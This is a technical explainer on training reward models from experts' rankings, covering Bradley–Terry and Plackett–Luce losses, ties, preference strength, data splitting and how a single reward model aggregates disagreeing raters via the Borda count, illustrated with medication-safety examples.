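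Raters' competence is best checked by topic, because a hospital pharmacist may know a lot about anticoagulants but little about children's doses. If two raters disagree about the anticoagulant warfarin and one of them often fails warfarin questions with known answers, the disagreement probably isn't about values.

Interviews come last, and their results also need some checking. Lin and colleagues tried to adjust a language model to reproduce each of nine experts' scores. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for only one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so Lin and colleagues suspect that some were rationalisations. The psychiatrists also gave their interviews after scoring.

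An explanation is therefore worth testing on new answers. If Rater C is looking for an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, adding a one-sentence reminder to some answers should raise Rater C's boundaries scores and leave Rater A's nearly unchanged. If Rater C's scores barely move, something else explains them.

### What a label stands for

Even after all these tests, a developer still has to decide what a rater's choice represents. Two papers from 2026 approach this differently.

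Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some choices don't reflect a preference at all. They borrow the idea from opinion polling, where people often answer questions on which they have no view. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A **non-attitude** has no opinion behind it, so the developer should drop it or give it less weight.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the rater forms on the spot and that may change with the wording. It carries some information, but the developer should use it cautiously and improve the question.
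- A **measurement artefact** comes from a fault in the task or a rater's failure to read properly. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A **genuine preference** is stable enough to train on, and disagreement between such preferences is worth preserving.

The evidence comes from two public datasets of ratings. In one, a person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical text at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. Those cases were already known to be inconsistent, so the figure doesn't show that most ratings lack a real opinion behind them. In the other, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts that meant the same thing.

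These were ordinary raters, and experts judging a drug interaction have far more grounds for preferring one answer. But a pharmacist may well have no real preference between two safe, accurate answers that differ only in their opening sentence. This is another reason to offer a tie option and to repeat some items.

However, removing inconsistent raters can change the results. In the second dataset, the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect people who use the same word differently. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test, and two psychiatrists who define a boundary differently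 might also pass.

The other paper, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives three possible reasons why a rater's choice should count. The rater may extend the designer's own judgement, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide. The right response to a disagreement depends on which reason applies, as the psychiatrists' split over disclaimers shows.

If the raters are an **extension** of the designer, meant to apply the designer's own judgment, they disagree because the instructions are flawed or because some raters misapplied them. A hospital that wants a disclaimer in every answer can write that into the rubric and overrule Rater A. The right test of a rater is then how well their labels match the hospital's own sample labels.

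If experts' rankings are evidence about a fact, at most one side of a disagreement is right. Whether disclaimers make people more or less likely to seek help is a factual question, and a study of users would answer it better than three psychiatrists could. When no such study exists, a majority vote is defensible. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a shared misconception means that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than relying on one rater.

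Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether patients find a disclaimer cold. The developer should then record the proportion of raters on each side, because a majority label would discard the split in opinion that the ratings were meant to measure.

If the raters have **authority**, their decision settles the question. A panel of patients might have it, but three psychiatrists would not, because they don't represent the public. In this case, high agreement is not a sign of good data. A 60–40 split is the outcome of the vote, and if dissenters were removed for disagreeing, the panel could no longer claim to represent anyone.

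## Training a reward model from rankings

Once a developer has decided what a rater's choice represents, they can use the rankings to train a reward model, whose scores should match the experts' order as closely as possible.

### A language model with a different last layer

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it produces a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The list has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. Normally the last layer converts this list into a probability for each possible next token. The developer replaces that layer with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score.

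The reward model takes the question and answer together as input and computes the score from the list at the answer's last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's list can reflect the whole answer. If an answer recommends ibuprofen in its final sentence, the lists for the earlier sentences can't reflect that recommendation.

Training usually adjusts the whole network as well as the new layer, so the score can draw on what the model already learned about drugs or statutes from ordinary text, and the choice of starting model matters. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports better results from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, than from the plain pretrained version or a larger 340-billion-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter answering model, because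 training the largest reward models was sometimes unstable. That also saved a lot of computing, but a small reward model may not know enough pharmacology to tell a correct answer from one that is plausible but wrong.

### From choices to scores

Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the scores of two answers to the same question. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

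Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, and if A leads by 2.5 it is 92%.

Training looks for the scores that make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a *loss*, a number that training tries to reduce. For one pair, with a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, the loss is

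$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower, so the largest losses come from pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin.

The calculation is a form of logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a simple reward model gives 2 points for a warning about bleeding and 0.3 points for every 100 words. It compares a 100-word answer that includes the warning with a 300-word answer that doesn't. The first scores 2.3 and the second 0.9, and from this 1.4-point lead the model predicts that 80% of raters will prefer the first. Training adjusts the two weights, here 2 and 0.3, so that such predictions fit the raters' choices.

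A real reward model has thousands of unnamed features, but it works on differences in the same way. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons provide information only about the weights of features that differ between the two answers. If both answers in every training pair warn about bleeding, the data don't show how much the warning is worth. The model may then give a high score to an answer that omits it.

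The gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. Suppose 95% of pharmacists prefer the clearer of two safe answers, and 95% prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one. The best-fitting gap is about 2.9 in both cases.

### Why scores for different questions are not comparable

The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same question, so adding a constant to all of those scores does not change it. Scores of 102 and 101 give the first answer the same 73% chance of being preferred as scores of 2 and 1. The constant could be different for every question, and comparing answers to the same question would not reveal it. An answer about warfarin with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about contract law with a score of 1.

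As a result, a single score can be hard to interpret. On a public test, the best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one. A developer can use such a model to pick the best of ten answers to one question, but cannot set a minimum score below which answers count as unsafe. If all ten answers are dangerous, the model will still rank one of them first.

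Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their reward model's scores by one constant so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Because the shift is the same for every question, it doesn't make scores more comparable between questions.

### Turning a ranking into pairs

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine ranked answers, therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers removed ties.

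The six pairs from a ranking of four answers hold much less information than six separate judgements. If a pharmacist ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 ways to rank four answers. Anything the pharmacist misread or overlooked can also affect several pairs. When calculating margins of error, 1,000 rankings of four answers should therefore count as 1,000 observations, not 6,000.

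Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. When they shuffled all the pairs together, their reward model *overfitted* in a single pass, which means that it picked up details of the training data that did not carry over to new data. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs trains on the same text eight times. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same *batch*, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment, and averaging their losses:

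$$L = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The model then reads each answer once and reuses its score in every pair, which also saves a lot of computing. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that averaging the loss over the pairs in each ranking keeps long rankings from dominating the training. Without averaging, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four, because it contains 36 pairs instead of six.

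### The Plackett–Luce alternative

The Plackett–Luce model uses the whole ranking at once. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the expert picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the answers numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_{i+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

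and the loss is $-\ln P$. With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged too, so longer rankings do not make the scores comparable across questions.

Of the four answers to the patient on warfarin, A advises against ibuprofen and explains why, B gives correct but technical pharmacology, C just says to see a doctor, and D says that ibuprofen is fine with food. A pharmacist ranks them A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5.

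| Pair | Lead of the preferred answer | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.079 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.474 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 |

The mean pairwise loss is 0.264. For Plackett–Luce, the powers of $e$ are 7.389, 2.718, 1.649 and 0.607, so

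$$P = \frac{7.389}{12.363} \times \frac{2.718}{4.974} \times \frac{1.649}{2.255} = 0.598 \times 0.547 \times 0.731 \approx 0.239$$

and the loss is about 1.43. The two losses are on different scales. A model that gave all four answers the same score would have a mean pairwise loss of 0.69 and a Plackett–Luce loss of 3.18.

Now suppose the scores stay the same but the pharmacist swaps two answers:

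| Expert's ranking | Mean pairwise loss | Plackett–Luce probability | Plackett–Luce loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.264 | 0.239 | 1.43 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.347 | 0.162 | 1.82 |
| D, B, C, A | 1.514 | 0.002 | 6.18 |

Swapping B and C reverses one of the six pairs and raises the losses only a little, while swapping A and D reverses five. A careless rater might make the second swap by favoring the friendliest answer.

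Such mistakes strongly affect training. For each pair, the gradient on the score difference is as large as the probability the model gave to the ranking opposite to the label. A label that correctly ranks A above D produces a gradient of 0.076, while one that wrongly ranks D above A produces a gradient of 0.924 in the opposite direction. At these scores, one wrong label cancels about twelve correct ones.

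### Pairs or whole rankings

In theory, whole rankings have a slight advantage. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods approach the right weights as the data grow, and that Plackett–Luce is more precise with enough rankings. The proof assumes that people choose as Plackett–Luce describes and that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Pharmacists are unlikely to choose exactly that way, and a neural network's score is unlikely to be exactly such a sum. Plackett–Luce also assumes that experts choose third place as carefully as first, which is doubtful near the end of a long list.

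The experimental evidence is more favourable to pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots from ranked examples, reports that Lee, Yi and Oh got better results with less computation by splitting rankings into pairs. It also cites Xu and Kankanhalli's proof that both models become fragile when preferences are nearly unanimous, though Plackett–Luce is less so. Developers still use both. *From Constitutions to Control*, for example, fits a Plackett–Luce model whose features are an answer's rubric scores.

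Averaged pairs are probably the easier choice for a first system, because most software supports them and they handle ties better. The complete rankings are still worth storing, because detecting hidden groups of raters with different preferences requires rankings of at least three answers, according to a proof cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026).

### Ties

The simplest way to handle a tie is to leave it out. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to declare ties between answers of similar quality, then dropped those pairs from training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* likewise dropped pairs whose votes averaged about zero.

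This throws away useful information. If a pharmacist declares a tie between two answers that differ only in their greeting, the reward model could learn from it that the greeting doesn't matter. One way to keep the tie is to count it as half a win for each answer:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(r_A - r_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so it pulls them together.

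A long-standing extension of Bradley–Terry allows for ties by adding a threshold $m$. A wins with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B - m)$, B wins with probability $\sigma(r_B - r_A - m)$, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $m$ at 0.69 and equal scores, each outcome has a one-in-three chance. If A's score is 2.5 higher and $m$ is unchanged, A wins 86% of comparisons, B wins 4%, and 10% are ties. Training can estimate $m$ along with the scores.

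Neither method suits a pair that the pharmacist marked "both unacceptable". Treating it as a tie would make the two scores equal without making either low.

### How strong the preference was

When experts also record how strong each preference is, the loss can use that information. One way is to subtract a margin $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

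The winner must now lead by more than $m$ before the loss falls below 0.69. Lambert notes that Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, after finding that it helped less as training grew larger.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced another method, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

With "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3, this has the same effect as including a strong preference three times. The paper compares the losses in several cases, including these:

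| Reward model's scores | Expert's label | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner leads by 3 | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Winner leads by 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Winner trails by 1 | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| Winner trails by 3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The second and third rows show the weakness of the margin, which penalises a correct order with too small a gap exactly as much as a wrong order. The scaled loss penalises wrong orders most heavily, particularly where the expert saw a large difference. It also gives less weight to slight preferences, which are more likely to be mistakes.

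On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, and those trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5. This is only modest evidence for the scaled loss, because part of the 1.2-point difference could be luck. For each method, the researchers saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench itself. Wang and colleagues report that the group used the scaled loss again for its next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference.

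The definitions of the strength labels probably matter more than the formula. *HelpSteer2-Preference* instructed raters to choose "slightly better" only when the answers were equally correct, and "much better" when one was correct and the other was not. A medical team could similarly reserve "much better" for pairs in which the losing answer might harm someone. Those pairs would then count three times as much as pairs in which the losing answer was only clumsy.

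Experts may use such a scale inconsistently. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) suggest asking raters which of two preferences is stronger. A pharmacist might say that A beats D by more than B beats C. The gap between the reward model's current scores for B and C then becomes the margin that A's score must have over D's.

They tested the idea with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, and their labels came from language models rather than people. One version predicted preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best existing method they tried, but another produced better answers. They suggest that accuracy can rise when predictions of weak preferences improve, even if predictions of strong ones get worse. A developer should therefore check accuracy on strong preferences separately.

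### Learning from ratings

A reward model can learn from experts' ratings of single answers instead of from comparisons. This method, called *regression*, trains the model to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the expert's rating, so predicting 3.2 for an answer rated 4 gives a loss of 0.64. The scores have a fixed meaning, such as 4 for "perfectly helpful", so a developer can compare them across questions and filter out answers below a threshold.

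The disadvantage is that the training data also reflects how strict each rater is. For example, a regression model would treat the strictest psychiatrist's low scores for boundaries as faults in the answers. Subtracting each rater's average score before training reduces this problem, provided that the raters judged similar answers.

The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* both rated and compared the same answers, so the researchers could compare the training methods fairly. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, about the same as the 92.7 for a model trained on the comparisons with the scaled loss. But the two kinds of feedback were not interchangeable, because raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

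Using both worked best when the model trained on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss, which scored 93.7. The reverse order scored 92.2. The researchers think this is because a model trained on comparisons produces scores from about −35 to 5, which are a poor starting point for predicting ratings from 0 to 4. The result suggests that a team with few experts would benefit from asking them for a quick rating of each answer along with the comparison.

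If a reference work can settle whether an answer is right, the label can be "correct" or "incorrect". Lambert describes *outcome reward models*, which learn from such labels to predict the probability that an answer is correct. That probability has a fixed meaning. *Process reward models* learn from labels on each step of the reasoning, and experts take much longer to supply those labels.

### Reward models that write before they score

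A *generative reward model* first writes an assessment of an answer and then gives a score or picks a winner. This should suit specialist questions, because the model can work through details such as the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen before it judges the answer. A pharmacist can also read the assessment and spot a factual error in it, which is impossible with only a score.

Training reward models to write explanations gave disappointing early results. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a RewardBench score of 88.1 for a model trained to write out the raters' explanations before choosing a winner, and 90.0 for a version trained to name only the winner. Both did worse than the models with a single numerical output. The explanations were short, free-form and about general topics, so detailed ones by specialists might work better.

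The starting model also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues failed to train a generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then switched to a related model that had already learned to reason before answering. They concluded that the method needs this ability. Lambert still finds that generative reward models tend to score lower than conventional ones on tests of reward models. Reasoning has improved so quickly that a developer should repeat this comparison on current models before relying on it.

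The extra computing that a generative reward model needs is a more lasting drawback. An ordinary reward model needs about as much computing to score an answer as a language model needs to produce one token, while a written assessment can take hundreds of tokens. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers, so written assessments of 300 tokens each would total about 77 million tokens. A team could use the ordinary model during training and keep the generative one for a sample of answers that experts will review.

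### Overfitting on a few thousand pairs

A specialist dataset may have only a few thousand pairs, and a reward model with billions of parameters can almost memorise them. The loss makes this worse, because it keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, even after the scores match the expert's ranking. Further passes over the data therefore widen the gaps, including those for pairs that an expert mislabelled.

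*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that making more than one pass over its 6,766 training pairs drastically raised the loss on unseen pairs. With one update per 128 pairs, the whole training run took only about 53 updates. Ouyang and colleagues also stopped after one pass. They found that changing the size of each update by up to 50% made little difference to their results, but extra passes quickly made the model worse.

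One pass is a sensible default, but some projects have used many more. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes training a reward model for long answers with 30 passes over feedback on 2,835 examples. The researchers kept the version that ordered the most pairs correctly on separate development data. This accuracy doesn't measure the gap between the two scores in a pair. If a model puts a pair in the wrong order, widening the gap from 1 to 3 raises the loss from 1.31 to 3.05 but leaves the accuracy unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so it is safer to track both accuracy and loss, and to stop when the loss on unseen questions starts to rise.

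### Splitting the data by question

The test data must contain different questions from the training data, so all the pairs from one question have to go in the same set. Suppose a developer instead splits rankings of four answers into pairs and sets aside a random 20% of the pairs for testing. For about 92% of the test pairs, the reward model will already have trained on both answers in other pairs. It may have learned that A beats B and that B beats C, so it can rank A above C without having learned anything about the subject of the question, and the test would mostly measure memory.

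Reworded questions need the same care, since "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Is Advil OK on blood thinners?" call for nearly the same answers. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and split their data by user, so that no user's questions appeared on both sides. A hospital could split by patient, and a law firm by case. Public tests need checking as well. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that 42 of its prompts were found, after the paper was submitted, to share a seven-word sequence with prompts in RewardBench. Removing them lowered the score only from 93.7 to 93.3.

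Splitting the data by question leaves the same experts in both the training and test sets. To find out how well a reward model predicts the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for raters outside the training set and 72.4% for those in it. All the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the drop could be larger for, say, a model trained on hospital pharmacists' rankings and tested on family doctors'.

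## What a single reward model learns when raters disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, even if the people who ranked the answers wanted different things. When 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the scores still put the two answers in a single order. In theory, training determines that order by a voting rule called the Borda count, whether or not the developer would have chosen that rule.

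### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. The most obvious example is the rater's identity. The reward model receives only the question and the answer, so it can't learn that one psychiatrist always wants a disclaimer and another doesn't. The term also covers a rater's unstated assumptions about the patient, passing moods, mistakes, and differences in instructions.

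The researchers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, to test the effect of mixed instructions. Its raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

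| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher than the safe one | More helpful response scored higher on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both still scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. It could not distinguish which standard each label followed, so it learned a mixture of the two.

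The experiment makes the problem somewhat worse than the original data would have. Most of the original harmlessness prompts were attempts to get a harmful response, so a reward model could predict the standard from the prompt. To remove that clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. Specialist data may contain similar clues. For example, if only emergency physicians rank answers to questions about emergencies, the question partly indicates who ranked the answers.

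### The Borda theorem

The Borda count of an answer is its average win rate against the other answers:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average of } P(a \succ b) \text{ over all other answers } b$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. When voters rank a list of candidates, this is equivalent to giving each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model puts the answers to a question in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The theorem makes three assumptions:

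- There are unlimited comparisons, so the win rates are exact.
- Every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.
- The reward model can give each answer any score, whatever scores it gives the others.

It does not assume that raters really choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, so it applies whatever the cause of their disagreement.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation behind RLHF to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count, so it doesn't avoid the problem either.

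### Three answers about a sore back

Suppose the patient on warfarin now asks what to take instead of ibuprofen, and the raters see three safe answers:

- **A, the direct answer,** recommends paracetamol and gives a dose.
- **B, the hedged answer,** says that paracetamol is probably suitable but that the patient should check with a pharmacist first.
- **C, the referral,** only tells the patient to ask a pharmacist.

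Sixty per cent of raters want a usable answer and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% worry about what the chatbot doesn't know and rank them B, C, A. Everybody prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to each of the others. The results are:

| Answer | Win rates against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B (hedged) | 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
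| C (referral) | 0.4 and 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% rank A first. C's score is 0 only because one score has to be fixed as the reference point. If the developer removes C from the data, A scores higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

### Why average win rates decide the order

Training stops changing the scores when the pulls from all the comparisons balance. At that point, every answer $a$ satisfies

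$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if $a$ is compared once with each other answer, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. For A, the model predicts 0.42 wins against B and 0.78 against C, for a total of 1.2, which matches the actual total of 0.6 + 0.6.

Now count each answer as half a win against itself, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The left side then becomes the same function for every answer:

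$$f(r_a) = \sum_{\text{all } b} \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

This function increases with $r_a$. An answer with more real wins must have a larger value of $f$, and therefore a higher score.

The model therefore matches each answer's total, but it can be badly wrong about individual pairs:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
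| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted order correctly predicts about 67% of individual choices, while the order A, B, C would predict 73%. Collecting more data of the same kind won't close that gap, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three win rates. A developer can check for this problem by asking many raters about the same few pairs and comparing the actual splits with the predicted ones.

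### Whether the Borda winner is the wrong answer

Whether B's victory is a mistake depends on how strongly the raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose each rater's favourite answer is worth 1, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0. The average benefits are then 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, the same as the Borda counts, and B is the best answer on average.

Suppose instead that the cautious raters have only slight preferences and value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. The others value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0. The average value is now 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B. Neither group's ranking has changed, so the reward model still gives B the highest score.

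Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with strong support from a narrower majority. Critics usually object that it rewards blandness. If a specialist system hedges more than most of its raters would like, this tendency could be one reason, though raters may also favour caution.

### How the other candidates change the winner

In the example, removing C makes A and B swap places in the ranking, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Making C rare enough has the same effect. If the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, B ranks above A only when C makes up more than 20% of the answers drawn.

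That share can depend on how many versions of each answer happen to be sampled. If the answering model writes three paraphrases of A and three of B for every C, then C is one answer in seven, or 14%, and A wins. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that reward models can treat that number as meaningful. They describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. This remedy needs a reliable measure of similarity, which is hard to find in medicine, where a single word can reverse an answer's meaning.

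The number of raters per pair also matters if the developer trains on majority votes. With very many raters, A would win both of its contests and come first. Halpern and colleagues call this the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. With only a few raters, the majority in a group often differs from the majority of all raters. In the example, B still wins with three randomly chosen raters per pair, by 0.68 to 0.65, but A wins with five, by 0.68 to 0.66. A developer could choose between three and five raters based on cost without realising that the choice might change which answer comes first.

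The assumption that each answer can have any score is also unrealistic. A real reward model calculates every score from the same weights, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model built on fixed features can misorder two answers even when every rater agrees on their order. For example, suppose a model could use only length, and every rater ranks a long, thorough answer first, a short correct answer second, and a medium-length answer with an error last. Because the longest answer wins both its comparisons, training gives length a positive weight, and the model scores the answer with the error above the short correct one. Large reward models use far more than length, and the proof does not show that such failures are common.

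### Votes don't show how much is at stake

Suppose a chatbot gets a question about back pain from someone who doesn't mention any medicines. One answer only recommends ibuprofen, and the other begins with a warning for people on blood thinners. The 80% of users who don't take a blood thinner gain 1 unit of benefit from the shorter answer, because it saves them time. The other 20% gain 10 units from the warning. Neither group gains anything from the other answer.

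| Answer | Share of votes | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Short, without the warning | 80% | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| With the warning | 20% | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |

The reward model scores the short answer 1.39 higher, although the warning is worth two and a half times as much on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college admissions chatbot learns not to mention Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, because most of its users are well off.

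This loss is most likely when people vote for what suits them personally. A pharmacist who knows that some readers take warfarin would probably vote for the warning, but one who pictures a healthy 30-year-old might not.

Better training on the same votes can't fix the problem, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with two imaginary populations. In one, half the people gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, so the average is a gain of 1. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average is a loss of 1. In both, half the people prefer the answer to an alternative worth 0, so the votes are identical. Any method that relies only on the votes must therefore make the same choice for both populations, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

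Even when the majority is right about every pair, the fitted order can be wrong. In another of their examples, the first answer gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing. The second gives 90% a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, and the third gives everyone 2. The average benefits are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in each pair. But the Borda counts are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25, so the second answer gets the highest score.

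The reward model still ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and similar for every answer. Raters' ordinary mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but a lasting split over disclaimers doesn't, because it affects some answers far more than others.

Training on ratings instead of comparisons would recover the average benefit if raters reported their benefits on a common scale, but the three psychiatrists' scores make that doubtful. An average also gives a lot of influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous.

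### Groups that pairs cannot reveal

Before deciding how to handle a disagreement, a developer would like to know whether the raters fall into groups. Comparisons of single pairs of answers may not show this at all. For example, half the raters in one population might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while the raters in another population are spread evenly over all six possible orders. Both populations would split evenly on every pair, although only the first has two opposing groups.

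| What the developer measures | Two opposed groups | All six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Rank B last | 0% | 33% |
| Choose B as the best of the three | 0% | 33% |
| Prefer B to C, among those who prefer A to B | 100% | 33% |

If each rater judges one pair and the developer has only the totals, the two populations look identical, and a reward model will give all three answers the same score. But the populations call for different decisions, because B is a compromise that nobody ranks last when the raters form two opposed groups, while a third of the raters in the other population rank it last.

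Rankings of three answers distinguish the two populations, because raters in one produce only two orders, while raters in the other produce all six. Asking raters to pick the best of the three also distinguishes them.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal the hidden types of rater, and that revealing them requires rankings of three or more.

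This result assumes that the developer doesn't know which comparisons came from the same rater. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from the same rater can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify all the types and their sizes. The last row of the table shows why. If the developer knows that the same person judged A against B and B against C, the two choices together reveal part of that person's ranking.

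The conditions are hard to meet because, in the models that Halpern and colleagues describe, a rater's preferences depend in a fixed way on known features of the answers, such as how cautious or detailed they are. A rater who wants caution in one answer must therefore want it in others. Pharmacists may well be more cautious about anticoagulants than about hay fever. If so, their choices on one topic would be little help in predicting their choices on the other.

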